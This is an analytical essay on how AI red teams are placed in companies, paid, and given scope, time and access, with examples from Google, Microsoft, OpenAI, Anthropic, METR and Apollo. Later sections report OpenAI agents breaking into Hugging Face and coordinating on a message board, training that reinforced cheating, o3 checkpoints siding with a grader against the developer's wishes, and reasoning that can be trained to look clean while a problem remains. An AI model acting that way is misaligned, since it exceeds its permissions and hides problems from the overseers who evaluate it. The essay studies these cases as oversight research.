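Working closely with developers can narrow what red teamers look for. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for faults related to the training and become less creative. Another described a manager who told testers to use their imagination because he assumed engineers had already fixed any problem described online. If he was wrong, those problems would have survived because testers weren't allowed to check for them.

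Few interviewees had any contact with the people they were supposed to protect. The outsourcing firm that placed recruited users among its professional testers was an exception, though it wanted those users as attackers. When asked whom their testing protected, interviewees gave vague or narrow answers, such as teenagers or "only consumers" of the company's shop.

Experts in a field can't always stand in for users, either. A team building an AI therapist consulted psychologists, but one of its engineers said the psychologists didn't know how generative AI works. He saw nothing wrong with the standard psychological questionnaires, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when the questions came from a machine, and the team shortened them.

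Two of the university researchers said that people in their position often report their findings directly to the regulators of the models they test, something companies largely avoid doing. University researchers can do this because no product manager decides whether they keep their jobs.

Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming early and continuing it throughout development, when changes are easier to make and fewer people have a reputation to defend. The advice is sensible, but their evidence is limited. They found some interviewees through other interviewees, who may have recommended people with similar views. All the interviewees worked in China, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The study has no limitations section, and the researchers didn't check the interviewees' accounts with the managers or engineers involved.

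The most memorable details also come from very few people. The same man described the boss's hint, the six juniors facing seventeen seniors, and the recruited users. The interviewee who said that closeness to developers makes testers less creative was a university researcher, so he may have been describing other people's work. The interviews are good evidence that these things happen, but not of how common they are or whether moving a red team elsewhere in the company would prevent them.

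### Where large developers place their teams

A company can put its red team in the product team, a central security group, a policy group, or an assurance group, whose only job is to check other people's work. The testers have a different boss in each place, and each boss has a different idea of what a useful finding is. A product manager wants faults that can be fixed before the deadline, a head of security wants to know how an intruder would get in, and a head of policy needs evidence that will interest governments.

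Google uses the central security model. Its AI Red Team works alongside the company's older red team, while a group in Trust and Safety tests for abusive content and Google DeepMind supplies research on new attacks. After an exercise, the AI Red Team writes a narrative of the attack and shares it with the relevant teams. Fabian and Rosenblatt say these results influence development and security spending. They don't name the executive the team reports to or claim that it can hold back a launch.

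Google DeepMind also runs safety evaluations of its own models. Goldman (2025) reports in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* that the red teams at DeepMind and OpenAI sit closer to technical security and research than Anthropic's does. OpenAI's red-team results feed into its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to stop launches over bad behaviour. That promise binds the executives who make the decision but doesn't give the testers a veto.

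Microsoft has a central AI Red Team that works with product teams before a release and informs the company's most senior executives. A separate process reviews products. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 100 red-team operations in 2025 and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Although the periods only partly overlap and one operation may cover several features, the central team probably doesn't attack most of what the company releases. It concentrates on the products that matter most. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says that review and red teaming covered every flagship model added to Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Microsoft's own Phi models.

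Westerhoff describes her team's job as giving product developers a strong signal and doesn't mention any power to stop a launch. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board for the most advanced models. According to Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*, an October 2023 analyst's summary, once models reached agreed levels of capability, the board reviewed them before their first release. Such a board at least separates the people who judge a finding from the people who built the product.

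Anthropic made the most unusual choice by putting its Frontier Red Team in the policy division under co-founder Jack Clark, who called the placement a "very intentional decision". When Goldman wrote about the team in September 2025, it had about 15 researchers. Anthropic's other safety and security teams, including one that improves the model's ability to refuse harmful requests, reported to the technical leadership. The Frontier Red Team also had orders to publicise its findings, and according to Goldman, no similar group elsewhere did.

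Anthropic has moved its red teaming several times. Clark once wrote that a group called Societal Impacts had led the company's early red teaming, with help from the policy team. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* then described a new research team for the most serious threats, led by someone outside the six safety-related teams it named. In March 2026 Anthropic put the Frontier Red Team into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reported. Clark, who was already in charge of the team, runs the institute.

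Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that a red team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives. She thought that putting this one under policy probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington, and that the company's talk of safety was also a business strategy. A team in that position has good reason to study weapons and cyberattacks, which governments worry about, but much less reason to notice that a nurse's summary puts the change of dose in the last line. Anthropic does other kinds of testing elsewhere in the company. Its *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* describes tests within Trust and Safety, done with outside specialists in subjects such as child safety.

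Dividing red teaming among several groups brings in more kinds of knowledge, but a failure that no group is responsible for can be overlooked. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads Microsoft's AI Red Team, argued in a Microsoft article for looking at all of a system's risks in one place before it is released to customers.

The Frontier Red Team's tests led Anthropic to launch Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model, with stronger protection against theft and blocks on questions about chemical and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution. It is the clearest case among these companies of a red team's results changing the terms of a release, though they did not stop it. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Goldman that the real test would be whether Anthropic puts its business interests second when its policy team raises a legitimate national security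 concern. He thought nobody could know that yet.

The team sits under policy but may be closer to model development than that suggests. Graham (2025), who leads it, says in a CV published by Congress that he is responsible for "evaluating and enhancing" advanced capabilities. If the same person has to make a model more capable and judge whether it has become too capable, he has a reason to be lenient about his own work. However, this is one line in a CV, and it may refer to something harmless, such as making the model better at defending computers.

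None of these companies says its red team can stop a release by itself. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a team that could block any launch would soon face pressure to find fewer problems. But testers need access to someone who can stop a release and whose own success doesn't depend on the launch.

### Why military red teams failed

The US military faced the same problem long before chatbots. A Defense Science Board task force, which advised the Secretary of Defense, reviewed red teams inside and outside the armed forces. In a memo forwarding the task force's 2003 report, the board's chairman, William Schneider, called the Defense Department's record "mixed at best". The report, *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, attributes most failures to a poor balance between independence and interaction.

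A red team could become too close to the organisation. The task force warned that the bureaucracy might "capture" it, or that the team might give up its own independence by trying to guess what its sponsor wanted to hear. A team could also be so far from decision-makers that they ignored it. If it rarely spoke to the people whose work it was testing, they dismissed it as another outside critic.

Some teams failed for simpler reasons. Members of the task force had served on red teams and had rarely received a clear statement of their task. Some teams lacked the people or money to give the defenders an interesting challenge. Others imagined an enemy who thought as they did. A team that leaked its findings also lost the trust of the people it was meant to help. That may be why Anthropic's team had to work out what it could safely share, as Graham told Goldman.

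For nearly two decades, the agencies responsible for American missile defence had red teams that designed ways for an enemy to get past it. Some of these teams had so little contact with the developers that their work tended to have little effect on the programme. In one long-running project, small groups of young officers and civilian engineers with no special knowledge built countermeasures with ordinary tools, and the military demonstrated several in flight. Even so, the task force couldn't tell whether the project had changed much. A second type of red team had to exchange details with the developers constantly, which the agencies found hard to sustain.

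The Navy did better with a programme it set up in the early 1970s to find weaknesses in its nuclear-armed submarines. The programme had stable funding, capable staff and access to details of the submarines. It reported directly to a senior official who was outside the submarine programme's management chain and had the authority to correct problems. Among the military examples, this comes closest to an assurance group separate from development. The testers were separate only in their reporting line, and they knew the submarines well.

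The Air Force's red team was also independent of the offices that ran projects, but it recommended improvements as well as finding faults. It counted an exercise as a success when the resulting data changed a development plan or a purchase. A software company could adopt the same measure. Thirty findings that changed nothing would then count for less than one that led the company to redesign how the assistant fetches patient records.

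The task force used "top cover" to mean support from senior people who ensure a red team's independence and make the organisation consider its findings seriously, though it need not accept them all. Without such support, even a large exercise can lose its purpose. The military billed Millennium Challenge, a large exercise it ran in 2002, as an experiment that would give the opposing side some freedom to act. The task force concluded that the organisers had arranged events in a way that ruled this out, so the exercise became more of a demonstration. The Chinese tester whose boss wanted the blue team to win faced a similar problem.

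Officers who used red teams to test new military concepts wanted them involved earlier, before people had staked large sums and their careers on an idea. The task force agreed that organisations often called in red teams too late, but added that heavy-handed criticism early on can kill a promising idea. Ren and colleagues don't discuss this risk when they recommend starting early.

These conclusions come from the experience and judgement of a group of senior advisers, who didn't count successes and failures or compare similar programmes with different reporting lines. The Navy's programme may have succeeded because of its money and staff rather than its reporting line. A submarine is also very different from a chatbot that its developer changes every few weeks. Still, the task force and the practitioners in China describe many of the same problems, more than twenty years apart and in organisations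 with little else in common.

### How close to the developers

Fabian and Rosenblatt describe Google's red team as a "sparring partner" for the company's defenders, the blue team, because its attacks prepare them for real attackers. The testers keep a detailed log and afterwards compare it with what the blue team noticed. The log also helps the blue team distinguish an exercise from a real attack. If the hospital's software company did this, it would learn both that the specialist got a record and whether anyone would have caught her.

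This sort of closeness should get more problems fixed. The engineers know the testers and can ask them what happened, so they are less likely to give up after ten tries. The testers know how the product works and can suggest practical fixes. But testers also learn the engineers' habits, and over time may try only the attacks the engineers expect. Friendship can also be a problem, because people don't like to ruin a colleague's release.

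A company can't detect this by looking at how many findings its engineers repair. Suppose a close team finds 30 serious flaws but doesn't report the ten most awkward ones, and the engineers repair 16 of the other 20. A distant team finds only 20 flaws because it knows less about the product. It reports them all, and the engineers repair eight. The close team has twice as many repairs and a repair rate of 80%, compared with 40% for the distant team. But the ten flaws it didn't report are probably the ones that would have delayed the release, and any of them might do more harm than the other 20 together.

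The Navy's example suggests that testers can know a product well and still be independent of the team that builds it. A company can let them work next to the engineers, read the design documents and attend meetings, as long as somebody outside the product team decides what they test, reads their full reports and sets their pay. The hardest part is probably protecting them from social pressure, because they still spend time with the engineers, whoever they report to.

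Occasionally bringing in people from outside the team would help with that, and with the loss of imagination. They might be testers from another product or outside specialists. Microsoft also wants outside specialists because, according to its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, no single internal team can fully replicate their knowledge. The missile-defence project suggests that people from outside the team need an insider to take up their findings, or the engineers may never act on them.

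For the hospital assistant, the software company could seat its security specialist with the product team but have her report to the head of security. She should be allowed to reopen a finding if a repair fails her retest. If she and the product manager disagree about how serious a flaw is, a third person should decide, much as the missile-defence agency used a neutral white team to get its red and blue teams to talk to each other. Any finding still open at release should go to the chief executive in the specialist's own words, not in the product manager's summary.

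In a company of a dozen people, the chief executive may want the release more than anyone. No internal reporting line can solve that, so a hospital buying from the company should ask to see the list of the red team's open findings before it signs the contract.

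## How pay, targets and working conditions shape what testers look for

A list of open findings contains only the flaws that somebody looked for and bothered to report, and pay influences both decisions. Few testers think only of money, but imagining one who does is a quick way to see which flaws a payment scheme will leave unreported.

### Salaries, hourly pay and flat fees

The software company's security specialist earns the same salary whether she finds thirty flaws or none. If she thought only of herself, she would work on whatever her manager notices and leave out findings that would make her unpopular, such as one that delays the release. But she can also spend weeks on an idea that will probably fail, which few other arrangements allow.

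Gillespie and colleagues point out that employers don't usually ask for or reward knowledge of languages, cultures, history or law. A salaried tester therefore has little reason to acquire it, and might never discover that the assistant misreads notes by doctors whose first language isn't English. Employees may also be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment, and those who didn't want it will probably do only what it requires.

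Hourly pay gives a tester a reason to make the work last. If the company caps her hours, she also has a reason to stop when they run out, even if she is close to finding something. Employers who worry about slow work may start measuring output. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems, and interviewed 22. Many felt pressure to work long hours because their employers measured productivity by time worked or by the volume of content reviewed. A tester judged by volume falls behind whenever she stops to investigate an odd reply, so she is likely to let it go.

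A flat fee pays testers nothing extra for working longer or harder. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul tried to make chatbots repeat the common prejudice against such universities. Each received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, and could leave at any time without losing any of the money. Only one person asked to stop early, by ten minutes, and 14 of the 20 said that the 45 minutes set aside for testing were too short. People who care about the result evidently do more than the pay requires, at least in a single session.

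### A bounty of $1,000 per finding

Bonuses can draw a nurse away from using the assistant normally, and they also influence which flaws an attacker goes after. If a flaw pays b dollars, takes h hours to look for and turns up with probability p, an hour of searching is worth

p × b / h

Suppose, with invented figures, that the software company pays $1,000 for any valid finding. Searching for an easy flaw takes 2 hours and succeeds 80% of the time, so a tester earns an average of 0.8 × $1,000 / 2, or $400 an hour. Searching for a deep flaw takes 60 hours and succeeds 20% of the time, so the average is $3.33 an hour. The company would have to pay $120,000 for a deep flaw to match the hourly earnings from easy ones.

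A self-interested tester will therefore report easy flaws until they run out and then move on to another company's bounty. The deep flaws stay in the product. Because nobody has searched for them, the company has no record that they might exist, and from the outside the product looks the same as one without deep flaws.

Many bounties have severity tiers, which pay more for worse flaws. In the example, a deep flaw has to pay 120 times as much as an easy one for both searches to be worth the same per hour. The company can reach that ratio by lowering the payment for easy flaws as well as by raising the payment for deep ones. If easy flaws pay $100 and deep ones $12,000, both searches are worth $40 an hour.

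| Terms | Easy flaw, per hour | Deep flaw, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 for any finding | $400 | $3.33 |
| $100 if minor, $12,000 if serious | $40 | $40 |
| $1,000 for any finding, plus a wage of $100 an hour | $500 | $103.33 |
| A wage of $100 an hour and no bounty | $100 | $100 |

This assumes that the easy flaw is minor and the deep one serious. Tiered payments depend on harm rather than difficulty, so a serious flaw that is easy to find would be worth $4,800 an hour. That is reasonable, since the company should want to hear about such a flaw first. A flaw that is hard to find and looks minor is worth almost nothing, however often it affects users. Flaw A, the missing drug, could be one of these if the company grades findings by what a thief could do with them.

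Tiered payments also give testers a reason to exaggerate a flaw's severity, and give a company that pays $12,000 for a high rating and $100 for a low one a reason to understate it. If testers expect to lose disputes over the rating, they will stop looking for serious flaws, however high the advertised payment.

Adding an hourly wage to the bounty does not make deep searches more attractive relative to easy ones. A wage of $100 an hour raises the value of both by $100, so looking for easy flaws still pays about $397 an hour more. The wage works only if the company assigns the deep search and drops the bounty or keeps it small. Each 60-hour search then costs $6,000 in wages, and since one in five succeeds, the company pays an average of $30,000 for each deep flaw. That is a quarter of the $120,000 bounty it would have to offer if testers could spend the same hours finding easy flaws for $1,000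 each.

If all the easy flaws were gone and testers could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, a bounty of $30,000 would also be just enough. The average cost to the company would be the same, but the tester would carry the risk. After five searches, or 300 hours, she would have a one-in-three chance of having earned nothing. Someone with rent to pay would want more than $30,000 to take that risk, or wouldn't take part.

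A company that pays testers for their time can't easily tell whether they searched for flaws. It can ask for a log of failed attempts, which it needs anyway to judge how hard a flaw is to trigger.

### Many searchers and the rule on duplicates

A company could also offer the same bounty to more people. Maillart and colleagues (2017), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied bug bounties for ordinary software and found that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. People bring different skills and habits of thought, so a newcomer may quickly see what a veteran has missed for months. If that holds for AI systems too, attracting ten different testers, probably including a pharmacist in the hospital example, will do more than raising the payment for the same ten.

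When there are many testers, several will report the same flaw, and a common rule is to pay only the first. Suppose ten equally good testers each spend two hours looking for the same easy flaw. One of them will almost certainly find it, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being first, so the search is worth $50 an hour to each of them, instead of the $400 it would be worth to a lone tester. With 150 testers it is worth $3.33 an hour, no more than searching for a deep flaw that nobody else is looking for. The rule therefore pushes testers towards unusual flaws, but it leaves most of the work on easy flaws unpaid.

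Competing to be first also changes what testers report. A tester will submit a finding before she has worked out how often it happens or what causes it, and she won't share a half-formed idea with anyone who might finish it first. If she suspects the company already knows about a flaw, she has no reason to mention it.

Unreported duplicates also distort the estimate of undiscovered flaws, which depends on the overlap between two teams' findings. A small fee for duplicates, say $50, would preserve this information. The company would have to stop paying it once a flaw became public, or people would submit copies of the published finding.

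Deciding what counts as a duplicate is hard with a chatbot. Sinha and colleagues recommend a separate entry for each way of exploiting an unfixable weakness, which is sensible for keeping records but expensive for a bounty. At $1,000 an entry, a tester who finds one weakness and rewords her request twenty times could claim $20,000. If the company pays only once per weakness, she has no reason to show how far the weakness extends. One compromise is to pay in full for the first example and again for any later one that still works after the engineers say they have fixed the problem.

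### Prizes

A prize for the most findings has the same weakness as a flat bounty, and some others. A tester who is far behind halfway through has no reason to continue. The leader benefits from hiding her findings until the deadline, which delays the company's repairs. A tester who spends the whole contest finding one deep flaw may win nothing.

Organisers can instead set everyone the same goal. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, describe HackAPrompt, a worldwide contest in which the goal was nearly always to make a language model produce one particular sentence. Its ten levels imposed different restrictions. Inie and colleagues wonder whether a goal like this influenced the entrants' strategies, and it almost certainly did. A fixed sentence makes thousands of attempts easy to judge and compare, because the model either produced it or didn't. But an entrant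 who noticed the model giving dangerous medical advice would have had no reason to write it down.

A contest is therefore better for testing a particular safeguard than for discovering unexpected harms. If the hospital's software company offered a prize for extracting an invented patient's record from a test copy, it would learn a lot about flaw B but nothing about flaw A.

### Unpaid work

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, most of whom had no formal red-team job. Their occupations ranged from distinguished engineer to inventory keeper at a cannabis farm. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, though to some extent they also worried about the harm these models could do. Many such testers posted their results on Twitter and Reddit, and a few became so well known that developers relied on what they published.

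An unpaid tester who wants attention will look for failures that make a good screenshot. An insulting or absurd reply spreads quickly, but few people would share a medical handover summary that puts a change of dose in the last line. People who attack models for fun also do less slow, repetitive testing, because they stop when they get bored. Inie and colleagues' interviews probably overstate how keen such testers are, because the researchers first approached the most active participants in online discussions.

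Gillespie and colleagues mention that some companies offer experts rewards other than money, such as prestige, job opportunities and credits for using the company's models. Credits are worth much more to a programmer than to a nurse, so this kind of payment affects who takes part as well as what they look for. Asking people from a marginalised group to share their experience of discrimination without pay can become exploitative. Singh and colleagues observe that volunteers at public events can only evaluate systems that developers have already built. Payment would not remove this limit, which leaves volunteers nowhere to report that the basic idea of a product is bad.

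### Targets that reward repetition

A manager who can't judge the quality of findings may count successful attacks instead, or calculate the share of attempts that succeeded. Suppose two testers each make 100 attempts. The first repeats one trick with small changes and succeeds 60 times, but reveals only one flaw. The second tries twenty different ideas five times each and succeeds 12 times, revealing four flaws. The first tester scores five times as high on either measure, although the second found four times as many flaws.

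Both measures penalize testers for exploring, because most new ideas fail. They also reward testers for choosing weak targets. A tester with a quota will choose an old version of the assistant, or a topic its safeguards barely cover, over the part of the product the company most needs to know about.

Testers can repeat themselves even when they aren't paid per success. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study received $38 however many attacks worked, but once one did, they tended to keep its structure and change the characters or the setting. One participant used the same strategy in five of eight attacks. The group judged 52 of its 82 attempts successful, but because of this reuse, that count overstates the number of different weaknesses found. The 45-minute limit and the sample strategies participants could copy probably encouraged reuse. A company that pays for every success gives testers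 a financial reason to repeat attacks as well.

A list of banned words is another easily counted target. An outside expert on a Chinese government project told Ren and colleagues that he received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. He could say exactly how much of the list he had covered, even if that revealed little about other harms.

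The software company could count distinct flaws instead of successful attacks, and give testers credit for a well-documented search that found nothing. Workers in Zhang and colleagues' study were more willing to accept measures that combined the amount of content with its severity. Somebody still has to read the reports and decide which flaws are distinct, and if the company skips this step to save money, it will end up counting attacks again.

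### Confidentiality

Confidentiality agreements make a finding less valuable to the tester. A salaried specialist loses little, but a volunteer who wants recognition can't show anyone what she did. She may decline to take part, or publish without telling the company first. A contractor can't use a secret finding to win the next contract, so pleasing the current client becomes more important.

Secrecy also lets the same flaw persist in several products. If a tester finds that one AI hospital assistant drops old brand names, she may be unable to warn a colleague who is testing a rival product. The colleague might then spend weeks on a search that a brief warning could have shortened.

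These agreements can also discourage testers from talking about their working conditions. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, point out that an agreement may cover the flaws a tester finds but not how the tester feels about the work. A contractor who isn't sure what the agreement covers, and wants another contract, will probably say nothing.

### What the work does to testers

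Red teamers often have to imagine how a cruel person thinks, get the model to produce something vile, and then read it closely enough to describe it. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees read white supremacist blogs to learn how the writers use language, then brought the material back to the team. Workers reported guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. Some had what psychologists call moral injury, distress at having acted against their own values. Testers who were better at attacking a model could feel worse about themselves because of what it produced. A bonus for each successful attack would therefore pay testers more for the work that upsets them most.

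In the survey, the nine red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content. Their longest stretch on a typical day was about an hour and a half, compared with three and a half hours for the whole sample. Across all 67 people, longer weekly exposure and longer stretches were both associated with worse sleep (correlations of 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match). Sleep quality still averaged between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Nine red teamers are too few to support separate conclusions about them, and people may have slept badly for other reasons.

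Kim and colleagues measured participants' state of mind just before and after the 45 minutes of attacks. Distress and negative feelings both rose, with effect sizes of about one; psychologists consider 0.8 large. Participants became more conscious of the stigma and less confident that others valued their group, though their opinion of themselves as individuals didn't change. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Participants also said the work gave them a sense of power, because they were protecting people like themselves.

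The study had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from doing a difficult task under observation. It may also understate the distress, because the researchers turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. The participants were provoking insults against themselves, which the software company's specialist would rarely have to do, so the study is better evidence about asking members of a stigmatised group to test for prejudice than about red teaming in general.

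Pendse and colleagues note that other testers, the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise, felt positive about the task. They had chosen topics they could tolerate, which may have helped.

Organisers can mistake low use of mental health support for good health. Nobody used the therapists on call at the 2023 DEF CON red-teaming event, and the organisers concluded that it had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may avoid therapists because of stigma or fear for their jobs. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, everyone had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it.

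### What support researchers recommend

Pendse and colleagues looked to other professions for ways to protect red teamers. Actors who play disturbing characters use routines for stepping out of the role, and then talk about the experience with other people. Red teamers could do the same, perhaps using a separate username for attacks. War photographers learn to monitor their exposure to upsetting images as they would their exposure to radiation. Therapists advise varying each person's cases, and content moderators advise turning off the sound or shrinking the picture.

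They also suggest that companies pay current and former testers to support their colleagues, keep counselling separate from the employer, and tell testers which safeguards resulted from their work. For contractors without health insurance, they propose a cross-company organisation modelled on the American actors' union. Sinha and colleagues want companies to limit testers' exposure and offer recovery services afterwards.

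The evidence for most of this is indirect. Pendse and colleagues collected no new data, and their paper reports no trial of these measures on red teamers. Their best support for the analogy with other professions is an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. The participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, including some when she communicated only by text. Among content moderators, talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress, while using mental health services made no significant difference. That doesn't prove that counselling is useless, since the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek it. Peer support is inexpensive, so a company could reasonably start there.

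Some protective measures make testing less thorough. One of Zhang and colleagues' red teamers liked working from a prepared list of prompts, because it was reassuring not to have invented them. But a tester who only works through a list won't discover anything its author hadn't thought of. A company could alternate days on the list with days of free exploration. Gillespie and colleagues warn that monitoring testers' moods, another protective measure, can turn into surveillance. Testers who think their manager will see the results will say they are fine.

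### Fatigue and turnover

Testers who get used to harmful content may stop noticing failures. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to such content can cloud a person's judgement. If 1 in 100 attempts triggers a flaw, a tester who recognises every failure has a 95% chance of finding it in 300 attempts. If she is so used to bad replies that she recognises only half of the failures, her chance drops to 78%, even though she logs the same number of attempts.

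Fatigue probably makes testers less inventive. Pendse and colleagues cite research in which prolonged, uncontrollable stress reduced people's creativity. They suggest that better care for testers might help red teams find more problems, but leave the question to future research.

Distress also makes testers leave. The woman who tests content for a Chinese online shop told Ren and colleagues that her team had once been mostly men. Some of the men who were uncomfortable checking pornographic images moved to other work or left. Managers thought women were more "stable" and less likely to resign, so they gradually gave all of this work to women. This is one person's account, but a company that staffs this way is choosing testers for their willingness to put up with the task instead of their skill at it, and giving the worst material to the people least likely to complain.

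Insecure contracts have a similar effect, because a contractor who finds a steadier job will take it. Suppose a new tester needs three months to learn how the hospital assistant works. If each tester stays for two years, the company gets 21 productive months out of 24. If each stays for six months, it gets only 12 productive months for the same 24 months of pay.

Turnover among testers most hinders the search for deep flaws, because those take the longest to find. A tester who works 15 hours a week needs four weeks for a 60-hour search. If she leaves in the third week, most of that work is lost unless she recorded what she tried and why it failed, so that her successor can continue from her notes. Bounties give testers no reason to write such notes, and weekly quotas leave them no time to do so.

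## What outside testers may see, whom they may ask and what they may publish

The developer decides what an outside tester investigates, how long she stays, which model versions and records she can access, and whom she can question. It usually also reads her report before the public does. The developer can use any of these decisions to make the report less worrying without changing her conclusions.

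### Scope and time

Suppose the hospital won't buy the assistant until an outside firm has tested it. The software company asks the firm to find out whether anyone without a login can get in. The firm searches carefully and reports that it found no way in. It never looked for Flaw B, which shows logged-in staff the record of a patient they aren't looking after, because it was asked only about people without a login. The report is accurate, but a hospital manager who reads only the summary will probably think that patient records are safe.

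On 29 July 2026, OpenAI and METR agreed on a far more ambitious scope for METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face. The agreement still excluded "How this behavior arose during training and how it could be addressed", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the message board on which the agents had communicated. They could describe what the agents did, but OpenAI supplied the account of how training had contributed. OpenAI wrote that its training had reinforced cheating, but METR had no mandate to check that account.

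A narrow scope can be reasonable, because three people with six days on site could hardly have also investigated a training run. But readers need to know what the agreement excluded, and a developer has little reason to point it out.

Time limits have a similar effect. Suppose the firm does look for flaw B, which a skilled attacker triggers in 1 of 100 attempts, and can make 60 attempts a day. In five days, it has a 95% chance of finding the flaw. In one day, the chance is 45%, so an honest report will probably not mention flaw B. Neither limit gives one person enough time to find a flaw that takes 60 hours of searching, so the firm would need to send several people.

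In April 2025, METR complained that it had too little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR had less time than it had for o1, an earlier model, and expected that the new models could score higher "with more elicitation effort", meaning more work to bring out their best performance. Its scores were therefore closer to a minimum than to a full measure of the models' abilities. OpenAI rejected the suggestion that it was compromising on safety.

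Outside testers seem to have been short of time rather than of models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI answered that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release. Early versions give testers a head start, but if the developer changes the model afterwards, some findings will describe a version that was never released. Testers described the same shortage of time more than a year later, telling Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes had days instead of weeks.

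### Models, records and staff

A tester who receives only the finished model can't see how it came to behave as it does. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who build them, argued in July 2026 that outside testers should also examine versions of the model saved during training, the data and tasks it learned from, and the developer's decisions, including what staff saw going wrong and how they responded.

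The developer's decisions matter because repairs can be superficial. Staff who notice alarming passages in a model's written reasoning might train it on examples of nicer reasoning. If they do this often enough, Apollo argues, the effect is hard to distinguish from training the model directly to produce reasoning that looks good. An outside tester who reads the finished model's reasoning may then truthfully report seeing nothing alarming, even if the problem remains.

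Apollo has some evidence that the stage of training matters, according to MINT Research. It tested saved versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version took the grader's side against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. But Apollo worries mainly about problems that appear partway through training and then disappear from view. This one got worse, so a test of the late version would have caught it. Apollo had also given the saved versions some extra training, which may have affected the figures. It hopes to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers accepting the idea.

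The company can narrow access to staff just as easily. Suppose the software company has 200 employees, three of whom know that the assistant keeps old ward permissions for too long. The company approves ten people for interviews. If it picks them at random, the chance that the firm meets at least one of the three is about 14%. If it instead chooses senior people who explain things well, perhaps quite innocently, it can reduce that chance to zero. The firm can then write that it interviewed ten employees and that none reported a problem with permissions.

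A manager in the room can have the same effect. In October 2026, METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR also asked for timely publication, and for openness about what evaluators couldn't see and what the developer removed.

### When the developer reads the draft

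The software company may have good reasons to object to a draft. The testing firm may have misunderstood how the assistant fetches records, and publishing the exact steps behind flaw B would help thieves. But the company can also remove the details that make a finding convincing. Suppose the draft says that 5 of 500 attempts displayed the record of a patient on another ward, but the published version says only that the firm "identified a weakness in access control". The hospital would know that there was a flaw, but not how worried to be about it.

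In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to review a report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR received redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both organizations revised their documents several times as a result. Such an exchange corrects mistakes, but it also gives a developer several chances to persuade a reviewer to drop an embarrassing phrase, and readers see only the last version.

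METR has still disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems speeding up AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

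Developers had more control over what appeared in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company that took part. The companies then approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A company could therefore approve only the reassuring facts. METR could decline to publish a misleading selection, but readers have to trust METR to do so.

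The terms were stricter still when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the arrangement, which lasted from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and lent them devices that never left the building. They found weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

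OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently reveal any redactions. This is worse for readers than a visible gap, because when evidence is missing, they can't tell whether the evaluators had none or OpenAI removed it. The delay also makes the findings easier to dismiss, because OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system while the two researchers were testing it. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

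Developers worry that reviewers will take trade secrets to a rival, as The Straits Times reports, or reveal them in a published report. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA. The worry is reasonable, but the information that would help a competitor is often what outsiders need to judge a model's risks. A developer can therefore remove important evidence for a legitimate reason.

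### OpenAI's embedded assessors

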